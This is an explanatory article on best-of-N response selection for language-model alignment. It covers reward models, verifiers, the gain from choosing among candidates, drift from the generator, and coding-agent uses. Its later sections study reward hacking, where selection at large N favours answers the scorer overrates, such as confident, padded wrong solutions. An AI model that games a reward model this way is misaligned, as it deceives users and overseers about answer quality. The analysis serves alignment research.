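# Best-of-N response selection for alignment: external reward models and self-selection

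## What is best-of-N selection, and how much can choosing one of several answers gain?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a scoring step gives each one a score, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Some authors call it rejection sampling or reranking.

Best-of-N selection works only because a language model can answer one prompt in many ways. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. Two runs on the same prompt usually produce different answers, and some answers are better than others.

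Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.01. Over several hundred tokens the product becomes too small to work with easily, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability. For the three tokens it is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6 (natural logarithms, here and throughout). An answer with a log-probability closer to zero is more likely, but not necessarily better.

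A model that has only learned to continue text can be fluent and still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Alignment here means bringing its answers closer to what people want. Writing an ideal answer to every prompt is slow, and for something like tone there may be no single ideal answer, so developers ask people to compare two answers and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

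Developers train a reward model on many such pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. In the usual statistical model, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win a human comparison 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

In-context learning can also steer a model without training. When a few example prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, come before the real prompt, the model's own answer tends to follow their pattern. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and the effect ends when the examples are removed from the prompt.

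### The procedure, and three questions inside it

Step by step, best-of-N runs as follows.

1. Fix a prompt and a number N.
2. Draw N answers from the language model, each independently of the others. These are the candidates, and the model that writes them is the generator.
3. Give every candidate a score. Whatever does the scoring is the selector.
4. Return the candidate with the highest score and throw the rest away.

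Best-of-N selection can compete with far more elaborate methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the example of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 4 answers significantly increased human preference for the system's answers, and choosing the best of 64 beat a version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI notes, however, that the best-of-64 system got to browse many more websites.

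Discussions of best-of-N often conflate three separate questions: what generates the candidates, what scores them, and where the knowledge of what makes an answer good comes from.

In standard best-of-N selection, a language model generates several answers and a separate reward model scores them using what it learned from human comparisons. The generator can instead score its own answers using demonstrations in its prompt, in which case the knowledge of what makes a good answer comes from whoever wrote the demonstrations. It can also sample many answers and return the most frequent one, which relies on the model's own tendencies and requires no new human guidance about what is good. A second model can also score from demonstrations, and a generator already trained on human preferences uses that training when it scores its own answers. Self-selection can therefore depend on human judgement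 to different degrees.

The distinction between better candidates and better selection matters most when interpreting experiments. If a researcher adds demonstrations to the prompt, samples 16 candidates, lets the model choose, and finds better answers, the demonstrations may have improved the model's choice or the candidates themselves. In the second case, a random pick would also have been better. Separating the two effects requires comparing selection methods on the same set of candidates.

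### What a perfect selector gains

An oracle that always picks the best candidate sets an upper limit on how well any real selector can do, though no such oracle exists for most tasks. With this oracle, and if the quality of the generator's answers to a given prompt follows a normal distribution, three quantities depend only on N.

| N | Average gain over a single sample, in standard deviations | Chance of beating a fresh sample | Greatest distance from the generator (KL divergence, in nats) |
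|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98% | 3.17 |

The gains are the expected values of the largest of N standard normal draws. For N = 2, the larger draw equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected value of zero and the distance has an expected value of 2/√π, so the gain is 1/√π, or about 0.564. There is generally no such simple formula for larger N, so people use numerical tables. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, lists the values up to N = 200, and a University of Washington table has the same figures for N = 2, 4 and 16.

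Multiplying these values by the standard deviation and adding the mean gives the expected score. If graders would give the generator's answers to some prompt 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then the best of 4 averages about 7.0, the best of 16 about 7.8 and the best of 64 about 8.3. Returns diminish quickly. The first three extra candidates add about one standard deviation, while the 48 extra candidates from 16 to 64 add 0.58. At N = 200 the total gain is only 2.75 standard deviations.

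The standard deviation here is the spread among the generator's answers to that one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and every sample gives Paris, the spread and the gain are both close to zero, however large N is.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and scored them with a large reward model, which stood in for true quality. They looked closely at the scores for four of the prompts, and all four distributions departed from normal in the same way, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones (skewness between −0.75 and −0.22). The shorter upper tail probably means that the best of many candidates is less far above the average than the table shows. The normal model still described how the gain grows well. It predicts that the achievable gain rises with the square root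 of the logarithm of the amount of preference data used to train the selector, and that curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in their best-of-N experiments.

The rate at which best-of-N beats a single fresh sample does not depend on how quality is distributed. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition. Draw N + 1 answers, give N of them to best-of-N, and keep the last as the fresh sample. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(N + 1) and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1). The same fraction is the chosen candidate's average percentile among everything the generator could have written, so the best of 4 is on average at the 80th percentile. Gains that look small in percentiles can be larger in standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 candidates moves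 the average pick only from the 94th percentile to the 98th, but adds 0.58 standard deviations if quality is normally distributed.

The formula N/(N + 1) assumes that no two answers have the same score. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that, when ties are possible, N/(N + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) has a matching result for the average percentile, which ties can only lower. For example, suppose a generator has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 returns the good answer 15 times in 16, but its win rate is 72% instead of 80%, because the fresh sample is also the good answer half the time. With this generator, the win rate cannot exceed 75% for any N.

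These comparisons also use the selector's score to decide the winner. A selector that rates answers by length also gets an 80% win rate at N = 4, measured by length. The formula applies to true quality only if the selector is perfect.

### How far the chosen answers drift from the generator

Best-of-N behaves in effect like a new model that favours some of the generator's answers over others. KL divergence measures how far this new distribution of answers lies from the generator's. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the generator, and it is measured in nats. If a procedure returned only answers from the top half of the generator's range, each of them would become twice as likely, and the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. For the top 1/N it would be log N. The divergence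 for best-of-N is a little lower, at log N − (N − 1)/N, because the best of N answers is sometimes still mediocre.

Every answer the generator could write has a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of N lands below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. The derivative, N·u^(N−1), is the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u. With N = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely and an answer at the median half as likely. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the generator's distribution is the average logarithm of this factor under best-of-N, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

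Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though papers had quoted it as exact for some years. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gave a short general proof of the bound and conditions under which it is exact, chiefly that scores vary continuously and no two answers share a score. Repeated answers break those conditions. In the generator with two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large N grows, while the formula keeps increasing. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as the one about the capital of France, the formula was already inaccurate at N of about 20. It is accurate for long, open-ended answers, where the same text almost never comes up twice.

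This distance matters because the generator has abilities the selector does not measure, and a small divergence is evidence that selection preserves most of them. If scores are normally distributed, no method that stays within D nats of the generator can raise the average score by more than √(2D) standard deviations. Mroueh derives this limit, as do Aouad and colleagues. At N = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 gains 1.77. For all four values of N in the table, the gain is between 91% and 93% of the limit.

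Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a stronger result under narrower assumptions. They show that, as answers grow longer, the average score of best-of-N converges to that of the best possible policy for a fixed divergence. Their proof assumes that the generator is memoryless, meaning that it draws each token without regard to the ones before it, and that the reward is a sum over tokens. No real language model or reward model meets these assumptions, as they acknowledge. The result helps explain why best-of-N does well in experiments, but it does not guarantee that it will.

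Best-of-N selection gains a lot per nat of divergence from the generator, but it needs many samples to reach a large divergence. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, and OpenAI's post estimates that reaching 10 nats, a level that reinforcement learning reaches routinely, would take around 60,000 samples per prompt. Beirami and colleagues also analyse another method, which keeps sampling until an answer passes a fixed score threshold. If one answer in four passes, this method needs four samples on average, the same number as best-of-4, and beats a fresh sample 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But it diverges from the generator by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4.

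### What an imperfect selector gains

Real selectors make mistakes, and a simple model shows what the mistakes cost. Put true quality Q and the selector's score S on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Then Q splits into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

Q = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E,

where E is also standard normal and has nothing to do with S. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the largest S. On average that largest S is the number from the table; call it m(N). The pick depended on S alone, so it carries no information about E, and the E of the chosen candidate averages zero. What remains is r·m(N). A perfect selector would have gained m(N), so an imperfect one gains the fraction r of the perfect gain, and the fraction is the same for every N. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection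 gain*, state this as a proposition.

A good selector with few candidates can gain more than a weak one with many. A weak selector (r = 0.3) choosing among 16 candidates gains 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations, while a fairly good one (r = 0.7) choosing among 4 gains 0.7 × 1.03 = 0.72. The weak selector would need 75 candidates to match that. Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the gain by a third, as does improving the selector from r = 0.3 to r = 0.4. A selector with r = 0 does no better than a random pick at any N.

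Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reach the same result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by starting from the score. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the share of any rise in the score that reflects a rise in quality is fixed, and equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If noise varies as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71, so best-of-N achieves about 71% of the gain an oracle would. Judging a best-of-N system by its selector's own scores will therefore overrate it.

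Jiang and colleagues tested the rule on video-generation models, where selectors had to pick the clip that best followed the laws of physics. In their held-out measurements, the correlation between score and quality explained about 63% of the variation in how much of the oracle's gain a selector recovered, which is decent support for so crude a model but leaves much unexplained. On 192 scenes, going from 4 candidates to 16 raised the quality of the best clip by 9.2 points on their benchmark, but none of the three selectors they tried at that stage reliably recovered the improvement. For one of the generators, taking the first clip scored 25.1, and choosing among four with an external reward model scored 25.8.

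The correlation r has to be measured among candidates *for the same prompt*, since the selector only chooses between those. A selector can look good across many prompts by scoring easy prompts high and hard ones low, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the difference on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The chance that a correct candidate outscored a wrong one was 0.79 when candidates from all tasks were pooled and 0.75 when both were for the same task.

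The derivation also assumes that r is the same across the whole range of scores. If scores are normally distributed and r is positive, adding candidates always raises expected quality, if only slightly. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls as selection gets stronger, so real reward models fail at the top of the score range in a way this derivation leaves out.

Within its limits, the model separates the sources of improvement. The average quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is μ + r·m(N)·σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the quality of the generator's answers, r depends on the selector, and N depends on the budget. A prompt change that raises μ by half a standard deviation improves quality about as much as the weak selector above did with 16 candidates, without any selection.

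### When there is nothing good to choose

A selector can only return something that the generator wrote. If each candidate has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. An oracle selector succeeds exactly that often. If p is zero, coverage is zero for every N. If p is one in a thousand, coverage is 1.6% with 16 candidates and 6% with 64. The drift formula implies the same limit, since best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it was.

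Average solve rates hide how often none of the N answers is correct. Iyengar studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. On average, the model solves a problem on 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, 10 attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Measured problem by problem, the figure is 61%, because 44 of the 128 problems almost never yield a correct answer. On those problems, a better selector helps very little at N = 10. Adding a second generator has limited benefit, because the two models Iyengar compared mostly failed on the same problems (their solve rates correlate at 0.80).

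Coverage rises with enough attempts, and success is then limited by how well the system chooses among the candidates. Iyengar works this out for a verifier, a selector that accepts or rejects each candidate according to whether it judges the answer correct. The system returns one of the accepted answers at random. Suppose each candidate has a 27% chance of being correct (p = 0.27), and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of all candidates, 24.3% are correct and accepted and 14.6% are wrong and accepted, so an accepted answer is correct 62% of the time. The system can't succeed more often than that, however many candidates it generates. It succeeds 54% of the time with 4 candidates and 62% with 16, even though 16 candidates include a correct answer more than 99% of the time. In the normal model, by contrast, a selector of fixed quality keeps gaining slowly without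 limit as candidates are added.

The measured gap can be larger than in this invented example. With many more samples from the Llama model, coverage on MATH reaches 98%, but the accuracy of majority vote, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%.

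## Why is the choice usually given to a separate reward model?

Majority vote does poorly on MATH because a model can repeat the same mistake until the wrong answer is the most common one. The usual remedy is to have a second model, trained on examples of better and worse answers, score each candidate.

### Training a scorer from comparisons

A developer typically starts from a pretrained language model. Its last layer turns an internal summary of the text (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model) into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces that layer with one that returns a single number, a weighted sum of the summary. As Liu and colleagues explain, training then adjusts the model so that these numbers fit a set of human choices between two answers to the same prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

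P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores.

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.3. From the difference of 1.2, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 77% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.26, and training raises A's score and lowers B's a little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.46, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about three times as strongly. People often disagree about a pair, and the scores can reflect this. If 60% of judges choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's.

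The formula uses only the difference between scores, which is all best-of-N needs. Every training pair compares answers to a single prompt, as best-of-N does, so training directly targets the ranking used for selection.

### What different selectors read and return

Preference reward models are one of several kinds of external selector.

| Selector | Reads | Returns | Source of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
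| Preference reward model | A prompt and one answer | A score | Human choices between answers |
| Outcome verifier | A problem and one full solution | The probability that the solution is correct | Solutions with a right or wrong label |
| Step-by-step verifier | A problem and a solution, piece by piece | A score after each step or token | Labels for each step, or only for the final answer |
| Model that writes a judgement | Written criteria, a prompt and usually two answers | A verdict in text | General training and the criteria |
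| Executable tests | A program | Pass or fail on each test | Whoever wrote the tests |

An outcome verifier is also called an outcome-supervised reward model, as in *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers. Like a preference reward model, it returns one number per candidate, but its training labels record whether an answer was correct, not whether people preferred it. A model that writes judgements is often an ordinary chatbot instructed to act as a judge. If it can only compare two answers at a time, finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament.

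### From summaries to school mathematics

Three OpenAI projects established the pattern. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid labellers to compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These rates roughly indicate how often any scorer could agree with one person's choice.

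The team used best-of-N to test four ways of scoring summaries. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and, for each score, kept the summary it ranked highest. Three of the scores came from reward models, and the fourth was ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting by ROUGE gave significantly worse summaries than selecting by a reward model, and their quality began to fall at a much smaller N.

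They also checked the scores directly against human choices. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, generally agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did. The log-probability that a summarisation model assigned to a summary was a poor predictor of human choices, and crude rules such as preferring longer summaries often did about as well. This is early evidence against the simplest form of self-selection, in which the generator returns the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

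Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the method to long answers in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based web browser to answer questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between the model's answers and trained reward models on about 16,000 of them. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter generator 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58% of the time, and adding it to best-of-N helped little.

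The perfect selector of the previous section would beat a fresh sample 98% of the time at N = 64, but only if the judge were also perfect. Human judges are inconsistent, so the 68% win rate isn't directly comparable with that figure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points.

The best-of-64 answers also beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the human comparisons were essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't be expected to win more than half the time. They concede that such a model still might, if it is less erratic than the demonstrators.

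In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to judge correctness instead of preference. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, and fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each of these, and the team labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. This gave the verifier about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them, but some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labelled correct.

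At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With 6-billion-parameter models in both roles, this slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was about the same as from making the model 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so at these sizes improving the candidates helped more than improving the selection. The researchers suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues and did not check the solutions thoroughly.

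The 6-billion-parameter system improved until N reached 400 candidates and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly, a case of reward hacking. A majority vote among the verifier's top-ranked solutions did better than selecting only the highest-ranked one. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

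### Recent use in coding systems

The best-documented recent uses are in software engineering, where a computer can run a candidate as well as score it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without extra attempts, and it listed separate "high compute" results that used parallel attempts. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded any patch that broke the visible regression tests (which check that old features still work), and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. This raised the score to 82%. The 4.8-point gain is the joint effect of the tests and the scoring model, so it is weak evidence about the scoring model alone.

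Other developers combined tests and models in a similar way:

- Trae, a coding tool, drew candidate patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, filtered them with the project's own regression tests, and passed the survivors to a selector agent.
- Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a system in which Anthropic's model did the main work and OpenAI's o1 acted as the "ensembler". It solved 65.4% of the problems.
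- *CodeMonkeys*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, sampled 10 patches per problem, each with a test script that the model had written itself. The tests cut the field to the three patches that passed most often, and a further model run made the final choice. It solved 57.7%.

CodeMonkeys falls between external selection and self-selection because a model wrote the tests, but running them produced information about each patch that did not come from any model.

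Users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex choose among its responses themselves. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's announcement that users could get several responses to one task and pick the best. Vaughan (2026) reports in a July blog post, *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, that the command-line version runs up to four attempts and that selection is still manual.

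### Reasons for an outside scorer

A reward model can hold information about human preferences that the generator lacks. Training a generator to imitate human writing rewards it for giving some probability to everything in the data, including the poor answers, as Stiennon and colleagues point out. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers learns which ones are better. It may add little, however, if developers have already trained the generator on similar comparisons.

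A second model may also make different mistakes. If a generator has learned something false, it may write a wrong answer and then rate that answer highly for the same reason. A separate scorer might not share the error. That is the hope behind using o1 to choose among patches from Claude, but using a separate model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers that started from the generator's own weights did slightly better than verifiers that started from the original pretrained model. They attribute this to the verifier having already learned the kind of text the generator writes, which makes its solutions easier to judge. Similarity to the generator can therefore help a selector, even if the two also share some errors.

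A separate reward model has practical advantages. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) note in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that when preferences change, the developer has to update only the reward model, not the much more expensive generator. A reward model also needs only text from the generator, so it works with a model that the developer can reach only through a paid interface and cannot fine-tune.

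### Accuracy is enough for choosing, though not for training

Best-of-N uses a reward model only to rank the candidates, so multiplying all the scores by ten or squeezing them into a tiny range leaves the winner unchanged. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, no other reward model can give best-of-N a higher expected true quality, for any generator and any N. This is because best-of-N with a perfect ranking always returns the truly best candidate in the set.

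Reinforcement learning is different because it changes the generator in response to differences between scores. If the generator's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the training signal is weak, even if the ranking is correct. Razin and colleagues tested this using a strong reward model as the measure of true quality. They made a copy that kept the ranking but pushed the scores closer together, then trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, against the copy. True quality rose more slowly than it did with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the generator's answer pairs correctly. How well a reward model works in training is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it selects answers.

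The proposition covers only perfect accuracy. Among imperfect selectors, one that gets more pairs right can still choose a worse response. For example, if the true order of four candidates is A, B, C, D, a selector that ranks them B, A, C, D gets five of the six pairs right but returns the second-best answer. Another that ranks them A, D, C, B gets only three pairs right, no better than guessing, but returns the best answer. Mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most, but a plain average over pairs counts all mistakes equally.

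### Testing reward models by the choices they make

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the *RMB* benchmark around this problem. They collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of potentially harmful request. They had 14 language models answer the prompts, and GPT-4 rated each answer on a five-point scale. From these ratings they made more than 18,000 pairs of answers and a set of best-of-N items, each with one winning answer and at least two worse ones. A reward model passes a best-of-N item only if it ranks the winner above every loser.

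Scores on best-of-N lists were on average 17.5 points lower than on pairs. GPT-4o, which had the highest overall score, got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right and 63.9% of the helpfulness lists. Much of the drop comes from the stricter rule for lists, which requires the judge to prefer the best response to every other one. A judge that gets each comparison right 81.5% of the time, with independent errors, would prefer the best response to both of two others 66% of the time.

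A check against real selection is more informative. Each reward model picked one of five answers to each prompt, and outside benchmarks scored the picks. The resulting ranking of reward models generally matched their ranking on RMB's best-of-N items better than their ranking on its pairs. RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that uses only pairs, matched poorly. The check covered only reward models that return a number, because using models that write judgements as selectors would have needed too much AI feedback. RMB's labels are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ratings on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, and GPT-4o may have gained from sharing the preferences of GPT-4, a closely related model.

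### The price is labelled data

A separate reward model learns what counts as good from labels, so the supply of labels limits it. When Nakano and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons, their reward model's accuracy rose by only about 1.8%. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification did not help when the training set was small, because the verifier overfitted to the correct answers before it learned general signs of good reasoning. Their labels were at least easy to produce, since a final answer is either right or wrong, whereas tone and tact can't be checked against a correct answer.

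Off-the-shelf reward models can be weak. Jinnai and colleagues compared three public ones with a stronger reward model on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and found average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40. Under the rule that best-of-N gains a fraction of the improvement an oracle would achieve equal to this correlation, these models would recover roughly a third to two fifths of the available improvement.

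The labeled answers also need to resemble the generator's. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on none of the generator's own answers correctly ranked 76% of pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs from the generator. One trained entirely on the generator's answers scored 63% and 66%, respectively. A developer can swap in a reward model without retraining the generator, but may have to collect new comparisons to make the swap worthwhile.

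Some of what a reward model learns carries over to other tasks. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against their Reddit reward model, and without any training on news, the summarisers wrote summaries of news articles nearly as good as the human reference summaries. However, summarising news is similar to summarising Reddit posts, and Zhou and colleagues found much less consistency across different kinds of request. Among their ten best reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Eurus-RM-7B passed 68% of the helpfulness lists and 54% of the harmlessness lists, while Starling-RM-34B passed 60% and 67%. On sex-related prompts in the harmlessness set, some reward models were more than 70% accurate and others did worse than chance.

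## What goes wrong when a reward model chooses from many answers?

A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still choose badly when N is large, because best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score. That score can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it, and each extra candidate is another chance to draw an overrated one.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who estimated too high, so the winner overpays.

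In the earlier example, where noise varies as much as quality, half of the rise in the score is a real gain in quality, so extra candidates still help. The rest is noise, which makes the chosen answer's score overstate its quality by 0.73 standard deviations at N = 4, 1.25 at N = 16 and 1.66 at N = 64.

Quality falls only if the errors are worst among the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 200 triggers a flaw, for example through a confident, padded style, and gets the top score despite being only average in quality. It would still put about 99.5% of random pairs in the right order, which would be an excellent benchmark result. If the quality of the other answers is normally distributed, best-of-N gives the following results.

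| N | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average gain in true quality over a single sample, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1.01 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.63 |
| 32 | 15% | 1.76 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.70 |
| 200 | 63% | 1.01 |

The answer a reward model picks from 200 candidates is no better than the one it picks from 4, but the scores don't show this because the winning score keeps rising as candidates are added.

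Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give a real example of such a flaw in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had a small language model write 1,000 solutions to a school word problem about how much laundry three people do. The reward model's top-ranked solution was long and had numbered steps, but it got the wrong answer because it halved the wrong person's laundry. It also left out the marker that the prompt required before the final number. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution ranked 976th out of 1,000. They argue that collecting more training data has limited benefit, because it is fairly easy to gather examples of good answers but not to list every way a bad answer could earn a high score.

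### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022. Asking people to judge the enormous number of answers involved would have cost too much, so they let one fixed reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models on its preferences, used those to select answers, and checked the selected answers against the fixed model. For best-of-N, a simple formula fitted the results:

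quality = d(a − b·d),

where quality is the gain over a single sample, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. In the normal model, the gain of an imperfect selector is almost a straight line in d. The constant a is the slope of such a line, and b·d² is what the overrated answers take away.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the divergence at N = 16 is 1.84 nats, so d is 1.35 and the gain is about 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 candidates. At N = 100,000 the gain falls to about 1.14, slightly less than at N = 64, which uses far fewer candidates.

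Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its answer quality peaked at a similar divergence, and the gap between score and quality was similar.

The formula is now mainly of historical interest. It is a curve fitted to the small models of 2022, it doesn't explain its own shape, and it has no term for the amount of training data. The 2026 scaling law of Aouad and colleagues has one. With M comparisons in the reward model's training set and a divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

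√(min(log M, K)).

While K is small, more selection improves results at the usual rate. Once K passes a level set by log M, results stop improving, and only more data raises the ceiling. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only about 12%. The law fitted the paper's experiments better than the alternatives tested, for both best-of-N and a softer reweighting of the generator's answers, and with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law describes what a well-tuned procedure can reach, so it levels off where the older formula declines. A procedure that keeps selecting harder can still drop below the ceiling.

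According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, the expected quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

The expected quality of best-of-N does not always have a single peak as N grows. Suppose that an answer at score percentile u has quality u − 0.6u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰, which rises, dips and rises again as u increases. Expected quality then peaks at N = 7, falls until about N = 27, and climbs again. It has at most one peak if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases, as in the example of the flawed answers. In that case, a developer with some reliable quality labels can find the best N by a simple search.

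### Is best-of-N the wrong method, or only easy to overdo?

Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions. Both analyze how far best-of-N falls short of a better model, called the comparator. The generator could also write the comparator's answers, but would do so less often.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success as average true quality, and the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality on the generator's typical answers. With too few candidates, best-of-N misses good answers that the policy it is compared against would have given, and this loss shrinks like 1/N. With too many, it picks answers whose scores are wrong. Since best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, the average squared error on the chosen answers can be as high as N·ε², which adds a loss of up to √N·ε.

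Setting N near ε^(−2/3) gives the best compromise, with a shortfall of about ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't improve on that rate in the worst case, whereas the best possible method falls short by only about ε. With ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants, best-of-N would use about 100 candidates and fall short by about 0.01, ten times the shortfall of the best possible method.

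Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, change how error and success are measured. They measure the reward model's error as the share of random answer pairs it puts in the wrong order, counting a mistaken tie as half an error, and they measure success as the win rate against a fresh sample. The loss from overrated answers is then at most about N times the pairwise error, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that sample answers and score them.

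Reward hacking can occur when N is too large. In an example where one answer in 200 is flawed, the pairwise error is 0.005, but the win rate peaks at about 91% near N = 20 and falls to 68% at N = 200.

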